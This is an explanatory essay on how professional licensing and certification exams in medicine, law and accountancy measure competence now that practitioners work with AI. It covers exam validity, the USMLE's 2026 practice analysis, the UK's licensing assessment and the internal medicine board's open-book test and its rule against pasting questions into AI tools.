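# Testing professional competence when the work is done with AI: medicine, law, accountancy and engineering

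## What a professional exam measures, and what AI changes

Doctors, lawyers, accountants and engineers sit exams before they may practise or use a professional title. Most of these exams are still supervised and taken without artificial intelligence (AI), although many of those who pass will work with it. A doctor can ask a language model for a list of possible diagnoses, a lawyer can have one draft a motion, and an accountant or an engineer can start from figures a model produced. Examining bodies therefore have to decide whether to keep testing what people can do alone, test what they do with AI, or do both, and the choice depends on what the exams are for.

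### Licences, certificates and what a score is evidence for

A licence is legal permission to practise a profession. Its purpose, according to the testing researcher Mark Raymond, is to protect the public. Certification is a professional body's statement that a person meets its standard, which is often higher than the licence requires. Licences are usually compulsory and certificates voluntary, but *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) gives the exception of teaching, where certification can be mandatory and so works as a licence.

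In the United States, a state medical board grants doctors a general licence to practise medicine. A doctor who also wants to be a board-certified plastic surgeon must train further and pass a specialty board's exams. States also license engineers and set the education, supervised experience and exams they need. In law, a state's highest court usually admits people to practise, and a board of bar examiners runs the exam. State boards of accountancy license certified public accountants, while in Britain professional bodies grant the chartered titles in accountancy.

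Buckendahl (2023), in *Evaluating Licensure Exams*, gives three reasons for examining candidates who already hold degrees: training programmes vary in quality, laypeople cannot judge a practitioner for themselves, and schools have a motive to keep students enrolled. He likens the standard to a driving test, because it marks the minimum competence to enter practice and does not predict who will do well. The content has to come from the job, so examining bodies survey what practitioners do (a practice analysis) before they write the exam blueprint, the published list of topics and skills with their weights.

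Nobody can watch every candidate practise, so an exam score serves as evidence that the candidate can practise safely. Validity is how far evidence supports the conclusion people draw from a score. Margolis and colleagues follow the measurement theorist Michael Kane in breaking that conclusion into a chain of steps. The score has to reflect the candidate's performance under standard conditions. That performance has to generalise to other questions of the same kind, and then extrapolate to real work. Finally, these steps together have to justify the decision to grant or refuse the credential.

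Extrapolation from exam scores to professional work is the hardest step to support. Licensing exams can't provide the ideal evidence, because people who fail never practise and so can't be compared with those who pass. Certification does allow a comparison, and Margolis and colleagues collect a good deal of evidence from medicine: board-certified internists were five times less likely than uncertified ones to face disciplinary action, and heart attack patients had 19% lower mortality when a certified internist or cardiologist treated them. These are correlations, to which Kane gives little weight, and two of the chapter's three authors work for organisations that run medical exams. The studies also predate ChatGPT, so doctors used no language model in either the exams or the work studied.

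AI can break the chain in two places. If candidates have it during the exam, the mark may no longer reflect their own ability. If only practitioners have it, the exam result has to be extrapolated to a rather different activity. It is more useful to treat these as problems of validity than as cheating. *Validity matters more than cheating*, written about university assessment, argues that cheating is a concern because it leaves nobody sure what the student has learned. Even when candidates have permission to use AI, the examiner may have no idea what the mark means.

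### Four things an exam could measure

Unaided skill is what a person can do without AI. AI-assisted performance is the quality of the work a person produces with AI available. Error-catching skill is the ability to notice and correct wrong AI output while leaving correct output alone. Rejecting or changing correct output is a wrong override. The definition of error-catching skill has to account for wrong overrides because someone who distrusts everything will catch every error but also reject good answers. An exam could also try to measure what the person adds beyond the AI alone. The simplest measure is the score of the person and AI together minus the AI's score alone.

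A candidate can do well on one of these and badly on another. Kaplan's *How Should Professional Exams Test AI Skills* (2026), an essay from a company that sells exams, suggests scoring how a doctor handles an AI's differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Suppose an exam presents ten patients with chest pain, and the AI's lists include the true cause for nine of them. The tenth patient has a tear in the wall of the aorta, which can kill within hours, and the AI's list omits it. Three hypothetical doctors take the exam twice, once alone and once with the AI's lists.

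| | Right alone | Right with AI | Caught the missing tear | Wrong overrides | Added beyond the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Dr Brook | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Dr Chen | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Yes | 2 | −1 |

Adams and Brook accept all of the AI's lists unchanged, so they get the same mark with AI, though Adams knows far more medicine and would have thought of the aorta when working alone. Chen is the only one who finds the aortic tear, but she comes last because she also removes the true cause from two lists that were right. Whether she is the worst of the three depends on how much more serious it is to miss the tear than to spoil a correct list, and a plain count of right answers treats the two errors as equal.

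Chen's negative number is plausible. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) cite a review of many experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but often worse than the better of the two alone. For checking tasks, they propose scoring both the share of the AI's errors that a candidate corrects and the share of true statements that the candidate wrongly changes. Scoring only the first would favour candidates who are suspicious of everything.

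There is some evidence that the ability to work with AI is partly distinct from the ability to work alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. They estimated each person's ability in both conditions. Even at the highest correlation they found, 0.64, at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI could not be predicted from ability alone. The people who performed best alone were likely, but not certain, to perform best with AI. The result supports measuring the two abilities separately, but it does not provide an estimate for doctors or lawyers, because the participants were not licensed professionals and the models (GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1) are far behind today's.

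The person's contribution is the most attractive of the four things an exam could measure, but probably the hardest to use in a licensing exam. Peh and colleagues, who are building a commercial test of it, define it as the difference that a person's judgement and actions make to the quality and trustworthiness of work done jointly with AI. They deliberately avoid testing knowledge of the job by supplying every fact the candidate needs in the exam materials. An employer comparing office staff might accept that, but a medical board could hardly do so, because medical knowledge is much of what a licence certifies.

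### The case for shutting AI out

If candidates may use AI, the exam measures the tool rather than the candidate. Examiners already know a milder version of this problem from open-book exams. Margolis and colleagues observe that if a layperson with unlimited time could pass a licensing exam by looking up the answers, its results would be meaningless. A candidate with a textbook still has to apply what is in it, whereas a language model can often produce the whole answer quickly.

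Peh and colleagues put the problem in a formula. Let F be the probability that a candidate can do the human part of a question; F rises with ability. Suppose a candidate who cannot do it pastes the question into the AI and sends back the reply, which passes with probability c. The chance of passing is then

P = c + (1 − c)F.

The researchers call c the question's AI floor. When c is close to 1, almost everybody passes and the examiner learns almost nothing about any candidate. When c is one half, the question gives only a third as much information about candidates whose ability matches its difficulty, so the examiner needs three such questions to get the information one would otherwise provide. Real candidates will mix copying with thinking, as the researchers concede, but it is hard to dispute that a higher c makes a question less informative. The value of c also depends on the AI model,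 so it can change whenever the model does.

AI can now pass many of these exams by itself, but defenders of the ban have a good reply. The Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy's *AI ChatGPT and Licensing Exams* (2023) argues that a machine's pass does not undercut the use of the exam to judge people, because the boards still need to know whether a human candidate has the minimum knowledge and skill. Similarly, a weightlifting contest still ranks the people in it even though a forklift can lift more than any of them. *Growing One's AI Tools* (2026) contains a similar argument that excluding AI suits the purpose of law and accounting exams, which is to certify knowledge that the individual holds.

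The best argument for AI-free exams is that checking an AI's work takes professional knowledge. A doctor who does not know that a diagnosis exists cannot notice that the AI has missed it. Kaplan, which wants AI in exams, agrees that a lawyer needs deep knowledge of the field to detect a flawed contract clause, and that an accountant needs it to find the defect in an automated audit. On this view, an AI-free exam already tests most of what someone needs to oversee an AI.

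### The case for letting AI in

Critics of banning AI from professional exams can argue that an exam without it measures a job that no longer exists. They can start from the examiners' own principle that an exam's content comes from practice. If a practice analysis finds that practitioners do a task with AI, an exam that bans AI for that task leaves out part of the job. Measurement specialists call this construct under-representation, the construct being the attribute the exam is meant to measure. The opposite fault is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something other than the construct affects the scores. A candidate who copies from an AI is a clear example. Each side is therefore pointing to a recognised error, and both objections can be valid.

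Kaplan's main evidence is a public database of more than 1,900 court rulings, from over 40 countries, on filings that cited cases which do not exist. Kaplan argues that almost none of the lawyers were incompetent by the standard their qualification measured, but that nobody had tested whether they could recognise fluent AI output that was wrong. The database supports this argument less strongly than Kaplan suggests. It does not include the total number of filings, so it cannot show how common the problem is, and looking up a case before citing it is an old duty that needs no special skill with AI. The rulings do show that people who know the law can still fail to check their citations, which an exam of legal knowledge would not have revealed.

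Some discontent with professional exams predates AI. *Practice-Ready Licensing* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 2024), by Deborah Jones Merritt and two other law professors, argues that US bar exams fall short of their aim of protecting the public. AI gives such critics a new and larger example. In education more broadly, an opinion piece from Nanyang Technological University (2025) suggests that if students will live and work with AI everywhere, exams should simulate that world.

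Much of the disagreement is about how closely unaided skill tracks error-catching skill in working professionals, which could be measured. If the two go together, an AI-free exam gives evidence of both, at less cost and with fewer ways to go wrong. If they diverge, as with Dr Adams, examiners who test only unaided skill have no evidence that the people they certify can catch errors. The positions can also be combined. Kaplan would test baseline knowledge without AI and applied judgement with it, for example in a two-stage exam. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out a stricter version for doctoral exams, in which timed written exams stay free of AI unless they have been redesigned for it, and students should audit, correct and defend what AI generates in any part that permits it.

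### Why the choice matters for oversight

Peh and colleagues note that employers, courts and publishers now hold people responsible for the work they send, however they produced it. *Passing is not entrusting* (Nica, Istrate and Povoa, 2026), a paper on intensive care, argues that a language model can pass a medical exam but cannot be held accountable for a clinical decision. So the AI proposes an answer and a licensed person signs it. This protects the patient or client only if the person who signs can tell a wrong answer from a right one, and the licence is a hospital's or law firm's main outside assurance that they can.

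Exams also shape what candidates learn because, as Kaplan puts it, "what gets assessed gets taught." Medical schools use exam blueprints to plan their teaching. Margolis and colleagues regard this as healthy when the blueprint covers the whole field and harmful when schools neglect whatever it omits. Students have less reason to learn to work without AI if they can count on it in the exam, and less reason to practise checking its output if the exam never includes it.

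A licensed person can fail as a checker in several ways, which are easy to confuse. Deskilling is losing a skill because a machine now does the work. Failure to acquire a skill, which medical writers call never-skilling, happens when AI does the work during training. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with that term and with mis-skilling, which means learning bad reasoning from uncorrected AI errors. *AI In Dental Education* assigns never-skilling to trainees and deskilling to experienced clinicians. This division is slightly too simple, because a doctor with twenty years in practice may still meet a condition she never learned to recognise.

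Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without adequate checking, and it can occur without any loss of skill. Dr Adams knows enough to find the torn aorta but does not use that knowledge, because a plausible list is already on the screen.

An entry exam taken without AI can reveal that a candidate never acquired a skill. It cannot detect deskilling, which sets in after years of practice and so requires a later test. Candidates can show automation bias only if they have a machine's answer to accept.

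## The US medical licensing exam and its 2026 study of medical practice

State medical boards in the US use the results of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) when deciding whom to license. The Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) sponsor the exam. USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026) describes the exam's three parts, called Steps. Step 1 covers the basic sciences in about 280 multiple-choice questions. Step 2 covers the clinical knowledge a doctor needs to treat patients under supervision, in about 316 questions. Candidates who pass both can take Step 3, a two-day exam for unsupervised practice. It has about 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 patient cases simulated on a computer. To pass a Step, candidates typically need to answer about 60% of the questions correctly.

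Candidates sit all three Steps at Prometric test centres. Staff scan them on entry, have them empty their pockets and inspect their glasses. Candidates put phones, watches and all other electronic devices in a locker. They may use a phone outside the secure area during an authorised break, but the ban on unauthorised help still applies. None of the nine rules of conduct names AI, but they exclude a language model just as they exclude a textbook or a friend on the phone, so the program did not need a separate rule. Security is also getting tighter. From 2028 the three Steps together will run on only 45 days a year, in seats reserved for USMLE candidates, according to the Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *USMLE to Limit Testing Dates Starting in 2028* (2026).

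### AI systems that pass the exam

The USMLE became a popular test for language models in early 2023, when Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) reported in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* that ChatGPT performed at or near the pass mark on all three Steps without special training. USMLE (2023) responded to such claims in a notice that February. The researchers had not used the real exam, which is secret. One study took its questions from an unaffiliated test-preparation company, and another used the free practice questions on the USMLE website. The studies also left out the simulated cases and any questions with pictures or heart sounds. The program concluded that there was not enough evidence that AI could pass, but said it would not be surprised if models improved dramatically.

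NBME researchers then ran the test more carefully. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 3.5 all 377 public sample questions, three times each. It scored between 58% and 72%, depending on the Step and the attempt, but it answered one question in five correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Kung and colleagues had left out questions to which ChatGPT gave no clear answer. The NBME researchers found that counting these as wrong, as they would be for a human candidate, lowered the earlier scores to 36%, 57% and 55% for the three Steps. NBME has an obvious interest in defending its exam, but its researchers reported higher scores for ChatGPT on text-only questions than the studies they criticised.

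Their more durable finding was that ChatGPT's answers barely followed a pattern that examiners rely on. Candidates who can answer hard questions can usually answer easy ones too, so examiners can infer a lot from a few hundred questions. The correlation between how easy human candidates had found a question and whether ChatGPT answered it correctly was 0.22 for Step 1, 0.23 for Step 2 and 0.03 for Step 3. ChatGPT also got many picture questions right without seeing the picture, and sometimes described graphs that nobody had given it. So a score of 65% from ChatGPT was not evidence of the same knowledge as 65% from a medical student.

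*Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?*, published in January 2024, reported that GPT-4 scored 84.7% on practice questions for Step 3, against 56.9% for its predecessor, though GPT-4 was tested on a smaller set of questions. In August 2025 OpenEvidence, a start-up with an AI search engine for doctors, reported scores on the USMLE of 100% for its own model and 97% for GPT-5. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, agreed in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* that a USMLE score was not the best way to judge the product in a clinic.

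It is still unclear whether models and people find the same questions hard. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, tested this on Spain's January 2026 exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They ran versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 in 12 configurations, and the best got 94.8% of 839 questions right. The correlation between question difficulty for models and for people was 0.40, which is higher than in the NBME study, though the two studies calculated it differently. The correlation is partly limited by the models getting nearly everything right. But when the researchers simulated models that were simply stronger candidates on the same scale as people, the correlation was 0.63. The models therefore seem to differ from people in kind as well as in ability. The researchers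 say this calls for caution in interpreting a model's score but does not invalidate the exams for humans.

However, AI's high scores make it much harder to let candidates use AI in the current exam. Suppose an AI answers 95% of Step questions correctly, roughly the best result in Spain, and candidates copy its answer whenever they are stuck. By the formula that Peh and colleagues proposed, a candidate who could answer 40% of the questions alone would score 97%, and one who could answer 80% would score 99%. Only two points would separate a candidate who should fail from one who should pass comfortably, so an exam that supplied AI would need different questions.

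As Yaneva and colleagues concluded, when technology changes how doctors practise, testing organisations have to check again whether their exams fit the job.

### How a practice analysis changes an exam

The USMLE program began that check in the last quarter of 2025. NBME's *2025/2026 Annual Transparency Report* lists the growing use of AI in clinical workflows among the changes that prompted it, along with new diagnostic technology, more team-based and outpatient care, and more emphasis on communication and health equity. The program had updated the exam's scope piecemeal over the years, and NBME judged that the scope now needed a systematic review.

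The hypothetical task of checking an AI-drafted note of a patient's visit illustrates how the process works.

1. Experts review the current content outline and task list. If they think that checking AI-drafted notes has become part of a doctor's job, they can recommend adding it.
2. A survey asks a representative sample of practising doctors about the activities they perform. For each one, the study looks at how often doctors do it, how critical it is and how important it is for safe and effective care.
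3. Analysts work out from the answers which tasks belong in the exam and how much weight each deserves. A task that doctors perform every day and consider critical has a strong claim. One that is common but trivial has a weaker claim.
4. The committees that govern the USMLE decide what to change. The survey informs their decision but does not make it for them.
5. The program revises the blueprint and does the statistical work needed to keep scores meaningful. USMLE's *Step 3 Exam Content* shows what a blueprint looks like: managing patients gets 32–35% of the weight, and communication and professionalism get 7–9%. Since the weights have to add up to 100%, a new task takes space from old ones.
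6. Candidates and medical schools get advance notice, and the new questions appear in the exam.

According to USMLE (2026), the expert panel met in person over several days in January 2026, and its recommendations shaped the survey. NBME expected the survey to finish in the third quarter and said the first results might come out in the fourth. Neither sponsor appears to have published any by early December 2026. NBME has ruled out immediate blueprint changes in 2026, so the governance decision and the steps after it have yet to happen. Neither sponsor's account of the study lists the survey questions, so it is impossible to tell how closely the survey covers AI, or whether its questions distinguish an AI that transcribes a conversation from one that suggests a diagnosis.

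### What a survey of doctors cannot settle

One weakness of the method is that it is slow. Alex Mechaber, who runs the USMLE at NBME, says that practice analyses typically happen every 5 to 10 years, which would put the next USMLE study between about 2030 and 2036. Reviews of the US engineering exams are also years apart. AI systems went from roughly the pass mark on USMLE questions to nearly full marks in less than three years. A 2026 survey could therefore be out of date before the first candidate sits an exam based on it, even if it described doctors' work quite accurately at the time.

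The program can change the exam without waiting for a survey, though. In June 2026, while the study was still under way, it expanded the nutrition content in all three Steps and began reporting candidates' performance on it. NBME cites a 2024 consensus statement that proposed nutrition competencies for medical students and trainees, and a meeting that the US health department convened in 2025. If the profession agreed on what every new doctor should know about AI, the program could presumably add it in the same way, so the delay depends at least partly on whether doctors can agree.

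The nutrition case also shows a more basic limit of practice analysis. It records what doctors do, while the consensus statement was about what they should be able to do. With AI, the two could differ widely. The survey might find, for example, that most doctors accept AI-drafted notes after a quick glance. That would accurately describe current practice, but it would be a poor standard for licensing doctors. Doctors also can't report AI errors they don't notice, so where automation bias is common, a survey will tend to make catching errors look like a rarer task than it should be. Asking how critical a task is, as well as how often it comes up, reduces this problem but does not solve it.

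Even a perfect survey of medical practice could not settle whether candidates should have AI in the exam. Suppose it found that 80% of doctors consult an AI about difficult diagnoses. One examiner might respond by giving candidates the same tool, and another by testing unaided diagnosis more rigorously. The choice depends on whether doctors who diagnose well unaided are also better at catching the AI's errors, which a survey of how many doctors use AI would not measure.

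One option between the two is to test candidates' knowledge of AI without giving them any to use. Practice-based learning, a category that includes biostatistics and research ethics, makes up 11–13% of Step 3. A question in that category could describe an AI tool that flags possible strokes on scans, give its false alarm rate, and ask how likely a flagged patient is to have had a stroke. Questions could also show an AI's answer, right or wrong, and ask the candidate what to do next. Neither kind would need a live model or a change to test centre rules. They would test only part of the skill, because doctors at work have to decide for themselves when to consult an AI and when to doubt it.

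NBME already relies on people to check AI output. It has been trying out AI-generated first drafts of exam questions, which doctors on its committees then correct and improve. Heather MacNew, who co-chairs one of those committees, says that many drafts have saved time, but that questions with several layers of decisions are easier to write from scratch. These doctors are experienced question writers, whereas a new doctor checking an AI's treatment plan has much less experience.

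### The British approach

The General Medical Council (GMC), which keeps the UK's register of doctors, uses a lighter method to update its exam content. Its Medical Licensing Assessment has a written knowledge test and an assessment of clinical and professional skills. UK medical students must pass both as part of their degree, while international doctors take a compatible exam called PLAB, according to the GMC's *Medical Licensing Assessment*. UK universities develop the students' knowledge test and the GMC checks its quality, as the Medical Schools Council's *Developing the Applied Knowledge Test* explains.

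The GMC's MLA content map serves the same purpose as the USMLE's blueprint. The GMC first published it in 2019, made small changes in 2021, and later revised it. According to GMC's *MLA content map* (2025), the revision followed a "targeted engagement exercise", came out in October 2025 and took effect in September 2026, so schools and students had eleven months' notice. The GMC calls the map a live document, and it changed the entry on polycystic ovary syndrome that same September. Updating the map this way is considerably quicker than running a study every 5 to 10 years, but the evidence is probably weaker, since consulting selected groups reveals less about ordinary practice than surveying a representative sample of doctors.

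Britain's speed has not so far led to a distinctive policy on AI in the exam. The GMC's *About the MLA content map* defines the assessment's purpose as ensuring that new doctors meet a threshold for safe practice, a standard that neither requires AI in the exam nor rules it out. The GMC's research on AI has focused on doctors already in practice. In its 2026 survey, more than one in four doctors reported improvements that helped them give good care, and AI was among the causes they cited most, according to *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients*.

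The GMC also commissioned in-depth interviews with doctors who had used AI in the previous year, asking among other things what they do when they disagree with it. Clinical Services Journal's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* reports that the doctors recognised the risks and felt confident about managing them. Their confidence is weak evidence that they can manage the risks, because doctors who don't notice an AI's mistakes have no reason to feel less confident.

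The British format may be better suited to testing this directly, because in a skills assessment an examiner could give a candidate an AI's reading of a test result and watch how she checks it and explains it to a patient. The USMLE dropped the clinical skills exam that was part of Step 2, so its nearest equivalent is the set of simulated cases in Step 3.

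## The internal medicine board's open-book test and its rule on AI

A US doctor who has passed the USMLE and trained as a specialist still has exams to take. Nearly 300,000 doctors hold certification from the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) in general internal medicine or subspecialties such as cardiology and gastroenterology. To stay certified, most must keep showing that their knowledge is current, a process ABIM calls maintenance of certification (MOC). ABIM lets them consult references while they do so, and in 2026 it confirmed that these may include AI, with one large restriction. ABIM ran a randomised trial to test the effect of allowing a reference work in the exam before it permitted one. It is unclear how far the result applies to AI.

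### Two ways to stay certified

Doctors choose between a long exam every ten years and the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, which spreads its questions over five years. ABIM's *Your Assessment Options* compares the two.

| | Ten-year exam | Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | One day every ten years | 30 new questions every quarter |
| Questions | Up to 240 | 600 over five years, of which a doctor must open at least 500 |
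| Time | 8 to 10 hours | 5 minutes a question, plus 30 spare minutes a year |
| Place | Test centre | Anywhere with an internet connection |
| References | UpToDate, supplied in the exam | Any resource except another person |
| Feedback | By content area, with the score report | Immediately after each question |

UpToDate is an online reference that doctors use to look up evidence and treatment advice. In the longitudinal assessment, doctors see an explanation and references after each answer, but ABIM does not decide whether they have passed until the end of the fifth year. Under ABIM's *MOC Policies*, doctors who fail have one more year to pass the ten-year exam.

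In summer 2026 ABIM reported that more than 92,000 doctors were taking the longitudinal assessment, and that 85% of those due for assessment that year had chosen it over the ten-year exam. So most of these doctors now answer the questions at home or at work, on their own devices, with nobody watching.

### The complaint about closed-book exams

Until 2018 doctors took the recertification exam from memory, and gastroenterologists objected. In November 2015 the medical news site Healio (2015) reported on a letter whose signatories wanted ABIM to end both the ten-year exam and closed-book testing. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) had already proposed replacing the exam with self-directed learning modules with continuous feedback.

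AGA representatives made their case at an ABIM meeting in March 2016. In their account, *Report from the ABIM GI Specialty Board Meeting*, published in The Hospitalist, they complain that testing doctors from memory doesn't match how they now work, with information a click away. ABIM responded by citing its research on the exam's validity. Both could have been right, because an exam can be unlike the job and still rank doctors correctly. For example, doctors who remember more may also be quicker to find and apply what they have forgotten.

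ABIM began an experiment to test this in the same month. Lipner, Bovell and colleagues (2015) had already tried three short open-book modules on 23 doctors and staff members and found the format feasible. According to Healio (2016), Richard Baron, then ABIM's president, announced the larger study and wrote that many people had told the board that online resources would make the exam more like a doctor's everyday experience.

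By September 2016 ABIM was proposing to replace the closed-book exam with open-book exams of two or five hours, which doctors would take in their own offices every two or five years. The American Gastroenterological Association told Healio that this still fell short of its principles, which included low-stakes testing. ABIM (2017) nevertheless announced that from 2018 doctors could use UpToDate in the ten-year exam and in a shorter test that they could take every two years.

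The AGA and three other societies later shifted their objection from closed-book exams to time limits and exams that permit only one source. The longitudinal assessment has a time limit but does not restrict candidates to one source. AGA's *Maintenance of Certification (MOC)* still lists the old objection to closed-book assessments, although neither route to recertification is closed-book any more.

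### The trial of UpToDate

In *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 825 doctors to take a test either closed book or with access to UpToDate, and with either typical time or 15 extra minutes. Everyone took the same 120 questions, in two modules of 60. The participants had passed ABIM's internal medicine certification exam or sat its recertification exam between 2012 and 2015. They were volunteers, and their results did not count towards certification.

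Doctors with UpToDate spent an average of 110.3 seconds on each question, compared with 79.2 seconds for those without it. According to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017), doctors opened UpToDate for 45% of the questions. If all the extra time went on those questions, each look-up took about 70 seconds.

Looking up answers took enough time that no one could do it for every question. Kuehn (2017), writing for the medical news site Medscape, reports time limits of two hours and two and a quarter hours. These must be the limits for one module of 60 questions, since 120 questions at 110 seconds each would take more than three and a half hours. A doctor who spent an extra 70 seconds on every question would need almost two and a half hours for a module, which is longer than either limit. Candidates therefore had to know a good part of the material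 already.

The most important measure was item discrimination, which is how well a question separates stronger from weaker candidates. If 90% of the best doctors and 40% of the weakest answer a question correctly, it discriminates well. If 70% of both groups do, it does not discriminate at all. The researchers estimated discrimination with item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate a person's ability to the chance of a correct answer. A standard version is

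P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the doctor's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The larger a is, the more steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

Average discrimination was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.35) in the closed-book conditions and 0.39 (0.37 to 0.41) with UpToDate. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. In the model above, the information a question gives about a doctor whose ability matches its difficulty grows with the square of the question's discrimination. The average open-book question therefore gave roughly a third more information but took 39% longer to answer, so the two formats gave about the same amount of information per hour of testing.

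The reference work made the exam better at telling doctors apart, probably because the more skilled doctors gained more from it, as Kuehn reports. A doctor who already suspects the right disease knows which article to open, while one who suspects the wrong disease may read the wrong article. *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education* raises another possibility, that open-book exams discriminate better because examiners write more demanding questions for them. That cannot explain the result of this trial, in which all four groups had the same questions.

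Lipner and colleagues also checked whether UpToDate had changed what the exam measured. If it had turned the exam partly into a test of searching, some doctors would have done well on the questions that reward a quick search and worse on the others, and a statistical analysis of the answers could have found two underlying abilities. They found one strong factor, with or without UpToDate. In ABIM (2017), Lipner said that the exam "did not become solely a measure of physicians' information retrieval skills." "Solely" is a sensible caution, because the analysis can't separate medical knowledge from search skill if doctors who know more medicine also search better.

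The effect of references on scores is less settled. ABIM expected UpToDate to have little impact on its pass rate, but *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References* (2018), a study of 546 doctors who took a subspecialty recertification exam, found an average score of 534 with references and 473 without, after adjusting for scores on their original certification exam. A board can offset higher scores by raising the pass mark, but time pressure is harder to fix. Doctors with references were 13 times more likely to finish a section with less than a minute left, and slow readers may lose marks for reasons that have little to do with medicine. In the ABIM trial, only 54% of the doctors surveyed afterwards said they had enough time to look things up.

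The trial had a strong design, but the people who ran it had a stake in the result. The ABIM Foundation paid for it, three of the four researchers worked for ABIM, and the supplier of UpToDate stood to win the contract for the real exam. The participants also had less reason to try hard than candidates whose certificates were at risk. Steven Weinberger of the American College of Physicians, who had received royalties from UpToDate, questioned the aim in the accompanying editorial. He thought it was more important for recertification to find and help close the gaps that matter in a doctor's own practice than for a question to separate high scorers from low ones.

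### What the rule on AI allows

ABIM requires every participant in the longitudinal assessment to accept a code of conduct. Doctors may use printed or electronic resources as they would in daily practice, but they may not seek help from other people or copy or share the questions. When language models became good enough to answer such questions, the permission to use resources began to conflict with the ban on sharing questions, because a doctor could treat AI as an ordinary resource and consult it by entering the question.

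ABIM responded by enforcing the ban on copying. In *To Share or Not to Share* (December 2025), it warned doctors against transcribing whole questions into an AI tool. Its president, McDonald, repeated the warning in *Protecting the Validity of Assessment* (February 2026) and announced penalties. ABIM had temporarily suspended "a small number" of doctors from the assessment. It had invalidated the results of an even smaller number, barred them from the longitudinal assessment and required them to take a supervised exam instead. McDonald gave no figures and did not say how many cases involved AI, as opposed to screenshots or discussion forums.

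According to ABIM, he said at a May 2026 meeting of the Internal Medicine Board that doctors may use any resource they would consult in practice, except another person, but may not copy full questions and answer choices anywhere, including into an AI engine.

Suppose a question describes a 70-year-old woman who became confused two weeks after starting an antidepressant and whose blood results show low sodium. It asks for the most likely cause from a list of options. A doctor taking the test is allowed to ask an AI model which antidepressants lower sodium, but not to paste in the question. But the doctor could also describe the patient in her own words and ask for a diagnosis. The AI would then do nearly all the reasoning, even though the doctor had copied nothing word for word.

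It is unclear whether ABIM permits that. McDonald's statement in May was about full questions and answer choices, which suggests that a paraphrase is acceptable. The code of conduct is stricter and forbids doctors to adapt or transmit questions "in whole or in part."

### Copyright and validity

ABIM defends the ban on copying on grounds of both copyright and validity, and the two grounds would justify different rules.

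The copyright reason is that ABIM owns the questions and wants to keep them secret. Hundreds of doctors write and review them, and have to replace any that leak. This concern is much older than language models. In 2010, ABIM sanctioned 139 doctors for soliciting or sharing exam questions in connection with a commercial revision course (ABIM, 2010). The concern also applies regardless of who chooses the answer, so a doctor who answers a question unaided and then pastes it into an AI tool still breaks the rule. If ABIM supplied a model inside its own software, as it supplies UpToDate in the ten-year exam and as US engineering examiners supply a handbook, the questions would not have to leave its control, and the copyright reason would largely disappear.

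The test's validity is at risk in two ways, and ABIM has mostly discussed one of them, leaked questions. It argued in its December post that a doctor who has seen a question before may get it right without knowing the medicine, which is unfair to everyone else and makes the score less informative. The other risk is that the AI picks the answer for a doctor who has never seen the question. That risk would remain even if no question leaked, and even if ABIM supplied the model.

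A ban on copying reduces that risk, because pasting is the quickest way to get an answer from a model. But the ban targets the text of the question, while the test's validity depends on how much of the reasoning the doctor hands over. A doctor who retypes the case of the confused woman gets much the same help as one who pastes it.

Enforcement has a similar gap. ABIM analyses response data for patterns that suggest doctors shared questions or knew them in advance, and it monitors AI tools and online forums for its questions. A doctor who gets an AI's answer to a new question has no prior knowledge for the first method to detect, and the second may miss her too if she paraphrases the case. ABIM may have other, undisclosed methods, but it concedes that it relies on doctors' professionalism to run the assessment outside test centres.

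### Does the 2017 result carry over to AI?

The open-book result probably carries over to the narrowest use of AI, which is looking up a fact. A doctor who asks an AI which antidepressants lower sodium is doing what she would do with UpToDate, only faster. She still has to notice that the sodium matters, suspect the drug, and apply what she learns to the patient.

The trial's result is much less likely to carry over when the model gets the whole case. Doctors need some idea of what they are looking for to search UpToDate and interpret what they find, while a model can read the case and give the answer. In the trial, the stronger doctors gained more from UpToDate. If candidates copied a model's answers, the weaker ones would gain more, because they have more wrong answers to replace. Candidates of very different ability could then end up within a few points of each other, as with the USMLE.

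Spain's 2026 specialty-training exams give some idea of how often this could happen. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón found that all 12 model set-ups they tested answered the same 81% of questions correctly. A candidate who copied from any of them would have got those questions right. The models did worse on questions with images, even when they could see the image. ABIM's questions are for practising specialists and may be harder, but newer models than those in the Spanish study are now available.

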